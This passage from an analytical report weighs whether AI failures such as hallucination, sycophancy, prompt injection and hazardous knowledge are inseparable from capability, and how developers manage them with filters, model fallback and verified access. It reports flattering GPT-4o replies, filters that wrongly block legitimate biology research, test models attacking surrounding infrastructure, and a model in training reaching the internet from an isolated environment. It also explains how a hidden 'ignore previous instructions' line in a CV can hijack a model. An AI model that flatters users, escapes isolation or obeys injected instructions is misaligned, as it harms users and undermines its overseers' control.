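One counterexample, a model with the capability but not the failure, can show that the failure isn't necessary. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents, meaning models that act through software tools. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large scored 47% and 44% on a hard science test. But on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, Llama's safety score was 0.78 out of 1 and Mistral's was 0.24. Such a comparison misleads if the models differ in some other ability that affects the safety score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, and the highest safety score, 0.89, went to the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which may just have been worse at the tasks. Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence that the failure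 is necessary, because developers use similar methods and may all have missed the same solution.

Comparing successive models from one developer can show whether better training reduces a failure without making something else worse. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Across 134 models, the correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones was about −0.7, which suggests a trade-off. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and also refused fewer harmless ones, so at least some of the earlier models' needless refusals were a fixable defect.

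The result depends on how the developer measures usefulness, and on whether training removed the failure or only hid it. The cause of any lost usefulness can also be hard to find. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that developers usually restrict a model's capabilities and teach it to follow human intentions in the same training process. They conjecture that the restrictions cause most of the loss.

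A proof is the strongest evidence that a failure is necessary, but only if its assumptions hold. The minimum error rate for facts such as birthdays, for example, doesn't apply to a model that abstains often enough. People can also mistake a proof that some failures must exist for a proof that they are common. A failure may come with a capability even if nobody has proved that it must. Skill at finding security flaws seems to come with skill at debugging, although none of the research described so far proves that the two must go together.

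The test for whether a flaw is inseparable in use is whether the same output would serve a different user. A vulnerability report passes because it also helps people fix the software, but an invented birthday fails because it is false whoever reads it. The test can mislead because almost any text has some legitimate reader. A few defence scientists need facts about weapons, for example, while millions of programmers need to debug. The test therefore also requires estimating how many people need the output and how much they would lose without it.

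When a subject is hard to remove from a model, training the model differently can show whether the difficulty comes from the subject itself or from how that one model happened to store it. Wybitul and colleagues' results with small models suggest that storage can account for much of the difficulty, but the test misleads if the new training also leaves the model knowing less about the subject.

### Six failures compared

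The table applies the tests to six failures from earlier sections. "None known" means only that the research described so far contains no example or proof.

| Failure | Equally capable model without it? | Falls with better training, at constant usefulness? | Proved lower bound? | Right for another user? | Cost stays high with different training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rare facts | Nearly | Largely | Yes, unless the model abstains | No | Probably not |
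| Citations that misreport a document in hand | Nearly, on simple material | Probably | None known | No | Not tested |
| Weapon-specific facts | Yes, for stand-ins in small models | Yes, with filtered data | None known | Rarely | No, for stand-ins in small models |
| General security skill | None known | No sign of it | None known | Often | Not tested |
| Persuasion by true information | None known | Not so far | None known | Often | Not tested |
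| Persuasion by falsehood | Nearly | Partly, with an instruction to be accurate | None known | Rarely | Not tested |

General security skill and persuasion by true information are the best candidates for failures that come with the capability. The strongest evidence is that other users need the same output, which would remain true even if developers' methods improved. The evidence about training is weaker, because holding an AI to human speed made it less informative and less persuasive, but a more selective method might preserve more of the information.

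Weapon-specific facts and persuasion by falsehood look mostly separable from useful capabilities, although the evidence on weapons comes from stand-ins. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, falls between the last two rows. Each statement might be appropriate for another user, but selecting them to mislead would not be.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren and colleagues asked whether published safety tests measure safety or just general ability. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation can range from −100%, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when the two are the same.

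| What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| It resists jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| It doesn't echo the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| It lacks hazardous knowledge of biology | −87.5% |

Capability tests correlate with one another at about 68% on average, so the top two safety tests follow capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. A developer could raise those safety scores by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They found that around half of the safety tests they studied were strongly correlated with capability.

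The correlation between a safety score and capability across models can help distinguish the two kinds of failure. If the score rises with capability, the failure shrinks as models improve, so it is unlikely to be a consequence of their ability. If the score falls, as it did for hazardous biology, the failure may come with the capability. But the correlation depends on how developers trained those particular models. Filtering training data has since removed the same kind of biological knowledge from small models with no measured loss of general ability, so even a correlation of −87.5% doesn't prove that a failure is inseparable from capability.

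Later studies have found that capability is less strongly linked to what models do than to what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to unsafe behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. Users rated both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet highly, but Gemini was among the models most prone to unsafe behaviour and Claude was much less prone to it.

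Wang and colleagues found that the link between capability and safety varied with the behaviour and the models sampled. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety), but the correlation weakened to −0.16 with 40 models. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 when the sample grew from 21 to 41 models. Both changes could be due to chance. Safety still differed between developers after adjusting for capability, which suggests that training choices matter, though each developer contributed only a few models.

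A trade-off found in a handful of models can disappear when more are tested, so a small sample is not enough to show that two qualities are inseparable. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between avoiding harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless behaviour. With 18 models, it was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

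### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

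The cause seems to have been a change in the reward signals used to score a model's replies during post-training. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Results on its standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release checks and released the update.

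Most of the five tests point to a defect. A version of the same model with more balanced replies already existed, and users went back to it. The comparison is imperfect because the rollback also removed improvements to the model's memory and the freshness of its data, and OpenAI's account gives no scores for the two versions. A different mix of rewards had produced less flattery, and no known lower bound prevents such a reduction. The lines about hunger might be useful to a novelist, but not to someone who is starving. The favourable trial also shows that developers can't judge whether an output is right by whether users like it.

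Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called the episode an "AI personality bug". That description fits the April update better than it fits flattery in general. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that desirable qualities such as trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. In the models Ren and colleagues studied, the tendency to echo the user grew with capability. It grew almost as strongly in base models, which had not gone through chat training, so user ratings can't be the only cause. Removing the excess was easy, but removing the milder tendency that remained may be harder.

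### Instructions hidden in a document

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model does this, it has treated the applicant's data as a command.

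In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by fixing the command in advance and sending the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next.

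A later paper, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026), tries to prove this. It starts from a security requirement. A model's decision about whether to refuse a request or use a tool may depend on what an untrusted text means, but not on how the text is encoded. For example, a request should get the same decision in plain English and in a simple code.

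Their argument has two main parts. The first is about how well anything can tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representations. If half of the examples are trusted, then

lowest possible error rate = ½ × (1 − D)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of representations are, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they don't overlap. If D is 0.98, even the best possible detector is wrong 1% of the time. The second part is about training. People can encode the same request in endless ways, but a developer can train on only a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on those examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

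Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence within such a model can guarantee perfect protection. This is a much weaker claim than that the model must fail at some minimum rate. A model trained on a finite number of sums also has no guarantee of getting every other sum right, but it may still do so. In one step of their proof, the researchers claim that the requirement must fail for some pair of texts, which doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee. In their own small experiment, two models refused the harmful request in all five attacks, although the wording of their replies changed.

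The proof applies only if the model processes trusted and untrusted text together, has no tamper-proof label for where text came from, and makes its security decisions through that shared processing. A developer could therefore avoid the problem by using separate networks for the two kinds of text, attaching labels that an attacker can't forge, or letting ordinary software decide which actions to allow. Researchers disagree about which of these can work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that developers must enforce the separation outside the model. Pant and colleagues also see promise in ASIDE, a design that represents instructions and data differently, starting at the model's first layer. Outside software could stop a hijacked model from sending an email, but it would have more trouble detecting that the model had scored a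 CV too high.

Training has greatly reduced how often prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in outside content, works. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of OpenAI's tests. The smaller models in the same family did slightly better, at 3.32% and 2.94%, so greater capability did not by itself bring greater resistance. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.21%. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so the improvement did not require a weaker model.

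Rare failures still matter when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, since real attempts are not independent and some attacks work better than others, but it shows how prompt injection can look like a fixable defect to developers who measure its average frequency and like a permanent weakness to a security team that needs a guarantee.

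Changing the user also gives a mixed answer. Someone who asks a model to follow the installation steps in a manual wants it to obey instructions in a document, but the recruiter wants it to ignore them. Developers therefore can't simply train models to ignore all instructions in documents. Obeying the applicant is wrong because the applicant had no authority to give the order, and a system could in principle keep track of who has that authority. So prompt injection seems to be possible because of the way current models mix their inputs, and following instructions may not require mixing them.

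### One label for two kinds of failure

"Hallucination" covers both inventing a birthday and misreporting a document. These have different results in the table because the minimum error rate applies only to facts missing from the training data. Even inventing a birthday involves two failures, since the model lacks the fact and also guesses.

A single score can hide this difference. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, combines accuracy with calibration. In the simplest case, where a model has the same confidence in every answer,

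Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

and lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and is 60% confident. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Another is right 90% of the time but also only 60% confident. It is badly calibrated, yet it gets a better score, 0.18, because it knows more. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores followed accuracy almost exactly across chat models, with a correlation of 95.5%. For calibration error, which leaves out the second term, the correlation was only 20.1%.

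A lower hallucination rate can come from more knowledge, fewer guesses or more careful reading. Developers can partly separate these causes by repeating the questions with the relevant document supplied. Errors that disappear came from missing knowledge, and developers can then check how often the model could have abstained. Errors that remain came from misusing the evidence, and adding facts to the training data would probably do little to fix them.

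## How is a flaw managed when it is left in the model?

Developers leave some failures in a model because removing them would cost too much usefulness, as with general security skill. Others stay because no known method removes them completely. Either way, the developer has to manage the risk by estimating how likely and how severe the harm is, choosing controls, measuring the residual risk, and settling who may accept it. A rough formula connects these steps:

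residual risk = number of threats × share that get past the controls × average harm of each

A threat can be a false answer or a harmful request. Models often invent people's birthdays, but this usually does little harm, so a check that takes little effort to run and catches most of them may be enough. Requests for help with a biological weapon are rare, but a single successful request could kill many people, so a developer may accept controls that inconvenience many honest users.

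### Controls in the data, the weights and the surrounding system

Siddiqui and colleagues sort controls into three layers. Data controls keep hazardous material out of training. Learning controls change the weights, for example by unlearning or by training the model to refuse. System controls leave the model as it is and act on its inputs and outputs.

A filter can block some of the harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a filter missed a tenth of the requests in those tests, and its failures were independent of Astra's, 0.85% would get past both. The true share could be higher, because a request that misleads the model may also be hard for the filter to recognise.

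Unlike removal, system controls such as output filters can catch a hazardous answer that a model produces by recombining harmless facts. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider the system layer the best defence against recombination.

Some system controls can offer guarantees. One approach labels each document by how much the system can trust it, tracks which documents influenced the output, and denies access to a bank account, for example, if an untrusted document influenced the output. But reliable labels are hard to obtain, and the tracking can take more computation than writing the answer. Filters take less computation and are much more common, but they rely on classifiers that sometimes make mistakes.

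### Where should a filter draw the line?

A filter's classifier is usually a smaller AI system that scores how likely each request or answer is to be harmful. The filter blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful content but also more harmless content.

In an invented example, a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Five harmful requests still get through.

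The developer could also choose a looser or a stricter threshold:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 100,000 |

Moving from the loose setting to the medium one catches 15 more harmful requests and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 600 for each extra catch. Moving from medium to strict blocks 22,500 more harmless requests for each extra catch. If a wrongful block costs a user £2 in lost time, medium is better than loose when a missed harmful request does more than £1,200 of harm on average, and strict is better than medium only when that average is above £45,000.

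The same reasoning gives a rule for a single request. Let p be the probability that it is harmful, H the harm if the filter lets a harmful request through, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile if

p > c/(c + H)

With c = £2 and H = £20,000, the filter should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. The rule for when a model should abstain has the same form. If H is the harm from a mass-casualty attack, most of the people blocked by even a well-designed filter will be honest.

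The average rate of wrongful blocks doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose 1% of the 10 million requests concern biology, and all the wrongful blocks fall on them. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but the rate for biology requests is 10%.

The rule also shows how a developer can reduce the damage without a better classifier. Sending a blocked request to another model lowers c, because the user still gets an answer. Verifying who the user is can lower p.

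### What happens when Claude Fable falls back

Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1's benchmark scores with the words "Default Fallback". According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, such as files and search results. If a classifier flags a request in certain areas, the system falls back to a less capable Opus model and runs the request again. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model wrote the answer.

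The benchmark label therefore suggests that an Opus model may have answered some of the questions. AA-Omniscience includes questions on health and software engineering, which might trigger a classifier. So Claude Fable 5.1's 68% accuracy is best read as a score for the whole system that customers use, although the published results don't show how many answers came from Opus. Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but companies that connect their own software to the model have to set it up, and without it a blocked request stops.

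Anthropic matches these controls to what each model can do. The table combines the Fable page with Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*:

| Model | Dual-use biology, such as virology | Offensive security, such as building exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No fallback | May fall back to Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Falls back to Opus 5 | May fall back to Opus 4.8 |
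| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Mostly fall back to Opus 5 | Fall back to Opus 4.8 |

Attackers and defenders do some of the same security work, and only part of that work is restricted. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 will search source code for vulnerabilities, but requests to search compiled programs may fall back. This may be because maintainers normally have the source code of their own software, while an intruder often has only the compiled version. The distinction is rough, since security researchers also study compiled programs for good reasons.

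Falling back to an older model works only if that model is good enough to help honest users but too weak to add much danger. Opus 5 is currently the fallback model for biology. Opus 5.5 was already capable enough to need the same kind of biology classifiers as Fable, so these restrictions may affect more users as the cheaper models improve.

### What wrongful blocks cost researchers

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for customers, calls them "deliberately conservative". Anthropic (2026) explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. It accepted many wrongful blocks because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

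Harmful and beneficial requests can look alike in this field. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic therefore built in what it calls a safety margin, which means the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

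In August, Anthropic narrowed the margin by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asking experts for comments, and retraining the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. A looser threshold alone could produce such a drop, but Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, most of the drop came from better classification. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of harmful requests either version missed.

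Patients, students and clinicians gained most, since they can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results. Researchers gained much less. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, a weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Researchers may also pay twice for a request, because Anthropic charges for biology requests that Fable 5 blocks before replying as well as for the answer from Opus. Anthropic says it charges for the blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

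The other published figure is much broader. According to *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 routes queries to Opus 4.8 via classifiers*, a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The remaining sessions include correct blocks as well as mistakes, so the figure doesn't give a false-refusal rate. It also averages over all users, so a virologist could have had nearly every request blocked while a novelist never noticed the filter. Judging how much the filter hinders science would require the share of legitimate requests blocked within each field, which neither figure provides.

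OpenAI also warns in "Path to Astra" that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, long-running tasks, and work with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses. The limits can therefore also reduce security, because attackers can still exploit weaknesses that defenders fail to repair.

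### Access for verified users

A request to build a working exploit is much less alarming from a browser company's security team than from an anonymous account. Developers therefore give some users more access after checking who they are. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced security functions, and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra also refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

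In November 2026, OpenAI released a security model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern that it could greatly increase the power of cyberattacks. Anthropic runs verification programmes for security work and for life sciences. The life sciences programme gives approved organisations its most capable models for internal research, which restores some of what the biology filters block.

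Verification favours organisations that can afford to apply. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that verification protects companies with large compliance budgets but leaves out many independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies depend on. Some of the benefit reaches open-source projects indirectly. O'Shei notes that OpenAI had already used an automated system to find and repair hundreds of flaws in one such project, Linux. But the maintainer of a small library can't count on a large company to check it for flaws.

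O'Shei also thinks that restricted access only gains time, since equivalent models will eventually become widely available. OpenAI largely agrees. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. The value of restricting access therefore depends on how many software flaws defenders repair before that period ends, and excluding the people who maintain widely used software wastes some of that time.

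### Checking facts by hand

The usual way to catch an error such as an invented court case in an ordinary legal brief is to have a person check the output before anyone relies on it, since filters for hazardous requests don't catch such errors. The persuasion experiments showed that readers can't reliably spot inaccurate claims, so the checker has to consult sources. The checker also has to read those sources rather than just confirm that they exist, because models with web search have often cited real papers that didn't support their claims.

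Checking a model's output takes time, and the time spent per error found rises as models improve. Suppose a brief contains 100 citations and a lawyer needs six minutes to check each one, or 10 hours in total. The lawyer spends half an hour per error found if 20 citations are wrong, but five hours if only 2 are. A busy lawyer may then stop checking, even though a single invented case could still be expensive.

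It makes sense for people to focus their checking where a mistake would do the most harm. They can also use confidence scores to check the least certain answers first, although this will miss wrong answers with high scores. Human checking is also hard to scale up, as the British government teams found when they used AI to search their own code.

### Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable?

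OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its main thresholds by what a model can do. It requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before releasing a model with "High" capability in a hazardous area. At the "Critical" level, this requirement also covers development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

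In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. In tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the host computer.

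OpenAI, which wants to sell the model, nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Besides the refusal tests, it cited a trial that gave models very hard security tasks and tempting chances to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These results show an improvement, but "Path to Astra" doesn't estimate the remaining risk of severe harm or state what level would have been too high.

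OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the controls change as a model moves towards release, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the details. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. Once staff start to use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so the model's behaviour and the classifiers matter more. After public release, OpenAI also searches for misuse across many accounts, which can reveal patterns that no single request would show. A model has to pass a safety review of both its abilities and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

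Incidents are another way to measure residual risk. On 20 September 2026, a model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Detection had worked fairly well but the response was slow, which a test of the classifier alone would not have revealed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A central control can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

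Anthropic also bases its biology controls on capability. It found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that wasn't available elsewhere. By contrast, Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable of the long research projects that lead to new and potentially dangerous discoveries. The key difference appears to be skill at original research, which also separates Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons from its CB-1 threshold for known ones. Anthropic made the classifier's scope wide at first and narrowed it as it gained confidence. Starting wide makes sense when the possible harm is irreversible, because a company can correct a wrongful block.

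Other industries often require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for a biology filter would have to state how many harmful requests the filter misses, how much those could contribute to a weapon, and why the other layers would catch them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls such documents an aspiration. The company doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a partial remedy, in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. They can question the evidence, but under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leadership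 still decides whether to accept the risk, while much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

### Why public weights change the problem

Most of these controls depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Users can run an open-weight model elsewhere, so the developer can't make every user keep a filter, verify their identity or send sensitive requests to a weaker model. It also has no record of requests to investigate and can't stop a copy once it has spread. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to get the decision right before release, whereas Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with a wide filter and adjust it two months later.

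Controls on what a model learns only partly carry over to open-weight models. Siddiqui and colleagues note that users can weaken a model's refusals by training it further. They conclude that controlling the training data is the most robust protection for open-weight models, because users can't activate knowledge the model never acquired. This works much better for keeping out facts about particular weapons than for keeping out general security skill. If an open-weight model has that skill, the remaining risk is close to the risk with no safeguards.

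Controls on hallucination are more likely than filters to stay in place after a model's weights are published, because they protect the person who uses the model. An attacker has no reason to keep a filter, but a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has good reason to keep the document search, the confidence threshold and the human check, since errors would harm its patients.

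## Should these failures be classed as defects or as risks?

A developer who uses filters, access checks and human review is treating a failure as a risk to keep within limits. A customer may see the same failure as a defect and expect the developer to repair it. The label affects who has to act and who pays. Suppose a legal research tool invents a court case, and a lawyer is fined for citing it. If the invention is a defect, the company that sells the tool should correct it by a set date and may owe the lawyer compensation. If it is a risk, the company should measure how often it happens, warn customers and offer ways to check, and someone with the authority should accept the remaining risk. The lawyer, having been warned, would then probably bear the loss.

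### Which failures count as security vulnerabilities?

Software security has a well-established system for reporting defects. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, so that users of the affected product can refer to the same problem. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to expose information, tamper with it or make a system unavailable, or as a set of conditions that allows a breach of security policy.

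An invented birthday doesn't qualify, because a problem with no security impact should not count under these rules. Knowledge of virology and skill at persuasion don't seem to qualify either, since neither gives an attacker access to the product. Prompt injection can qualify, for example if an instruction hidden in a web page makes an assistant send a user's private email to a stranger.

The organisations that assign identifiers to failures should do so whether or not a fix is available, and they may not base that decision solely on the product's use of AI.

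NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a narrower view. It argues that CVE identifiers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", while most attacks on models exploit properties that all models share, so an entry for one model would give its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA blames a successful jailbreak on the application that failed to detect it. It makes an exception for a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned, because the hidden behaviour then belongs to one particular file of weights.

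NVIDIA is right that an entry is most useful when there is something specific to replace. But these weaknesses are worse in some models than in others. Prompt injection works far less often on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a company choosing between the two would want to know that.

A failure rate is hard to fit into a system built for single bugs. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that a problem with a machine-learning model has to be statistically valid, and that concerns such as bias go beyond security. If a model is known to get 5% of medical questions wrong, a tester who finds one wrong answer has discovered nothing new. The tester would have to show that the model fails unusually often on some kind of question. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed a reporting system for AI "flaws", a broader category than security vulnerabilities. The CVE Board, which oversees identifiers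 for security vulnerabilities, has also discussed the need for more precise guidance on AI, according to its minutes.

Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting problems, have made a similar distinction. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and false answers because they were not separate bugs it could fix directly. Its later policy on CVE identifiers covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks that get past its safeguards on a wide range of hazardous questions, which treats the failed safeguard as the defect rather than the knowledge it was meant to protect. Likewise, under the CVE rules, slipping past a detector doesn't normally count as a vulnerability, but it can if the product explicitly claims to detect that pattern.

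Standards bodies tend to describe these failures as risks. The generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "confabulation", its word for hallucination, and easier access to information about weapons among the risks that organisations should manage. The profile is voluntary, so it sets no deadline for repairs and gives nobody a right to compensation.

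### When does product law call a design defective?

US product law separates mistakes in making a product from mistakes in designing it. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect because it differs from the other bottles. A model that invents a birthday, however, is working as its developer built it, so an injured person would usually have to argue that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate.

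Many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable harm. They weigh the harm it would have prevented against its expense and any loss of usefulness. This is close to asking what would be lost by removing the flaw, except that a court also has to value the harm. The alternative must have been feasible when the company sold the product. A training method invented in 2026 therefore doesn't make a 2024 model defective, but it can count against a company that doesn't use it in a new model.

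A separate doctrine covers products that are unavoidably unsafe. The traditional example is the early rabies vaccine, which could do serious harm but protected people from a disease that is almost always fatal. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. A model's general skill at finding security flaws looks similar, because nobody knows how to remove the danger and keep the benefit. But a patient who accepts a vaccine gets both the warning and the protection. If an intruder uses a model to attack a hospital's network, the hospital may never have been the developer's customer, and a warning in the user manual would not help it.

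The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A court can presume the defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

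The directive would suit a case in which a medical assistant gives a false dose and a patient is hurt, but it fits most of these failures less well. People can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so the lawyer with the invented case would get nothing. The directive's preamble also excludes information from the meaning of "product", so it is debatable whether a chatbot's false answer is covered.

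### False statements about real people

Courts have already had to decide who is responsible for a hallucination that damages someone's reputation. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. When a user typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and subscription traps.

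Google's system had confused the publisher with other companies. The source it cited first, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher. The system therefore had the relevant document and misused it, which is a different failure from guessing at a fact missing from the training data.

Google argued that it was only summarising other people's websites. The court replied that the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and that Google had chosen to offer the AI and controlled its algorithms. Under the German law on interference with a person's or company's rights, the publisher did not have to prove that Google was at fault.

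Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check, but held that this doesn't excuse a false statement that readers can understand on its own. It added that the overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

Earlier German rulings had protected search engines from a general duty to check the pages they list, partly because the internet would be unusable without search. The court declined to extend this protection to AI Overviews. People can find pages without a summary, and Google can compare a summary with its sources even if it has no contact with the websites' owners. At the hearing, Google suggested that liability would make AI search impossible but offered no evidence.

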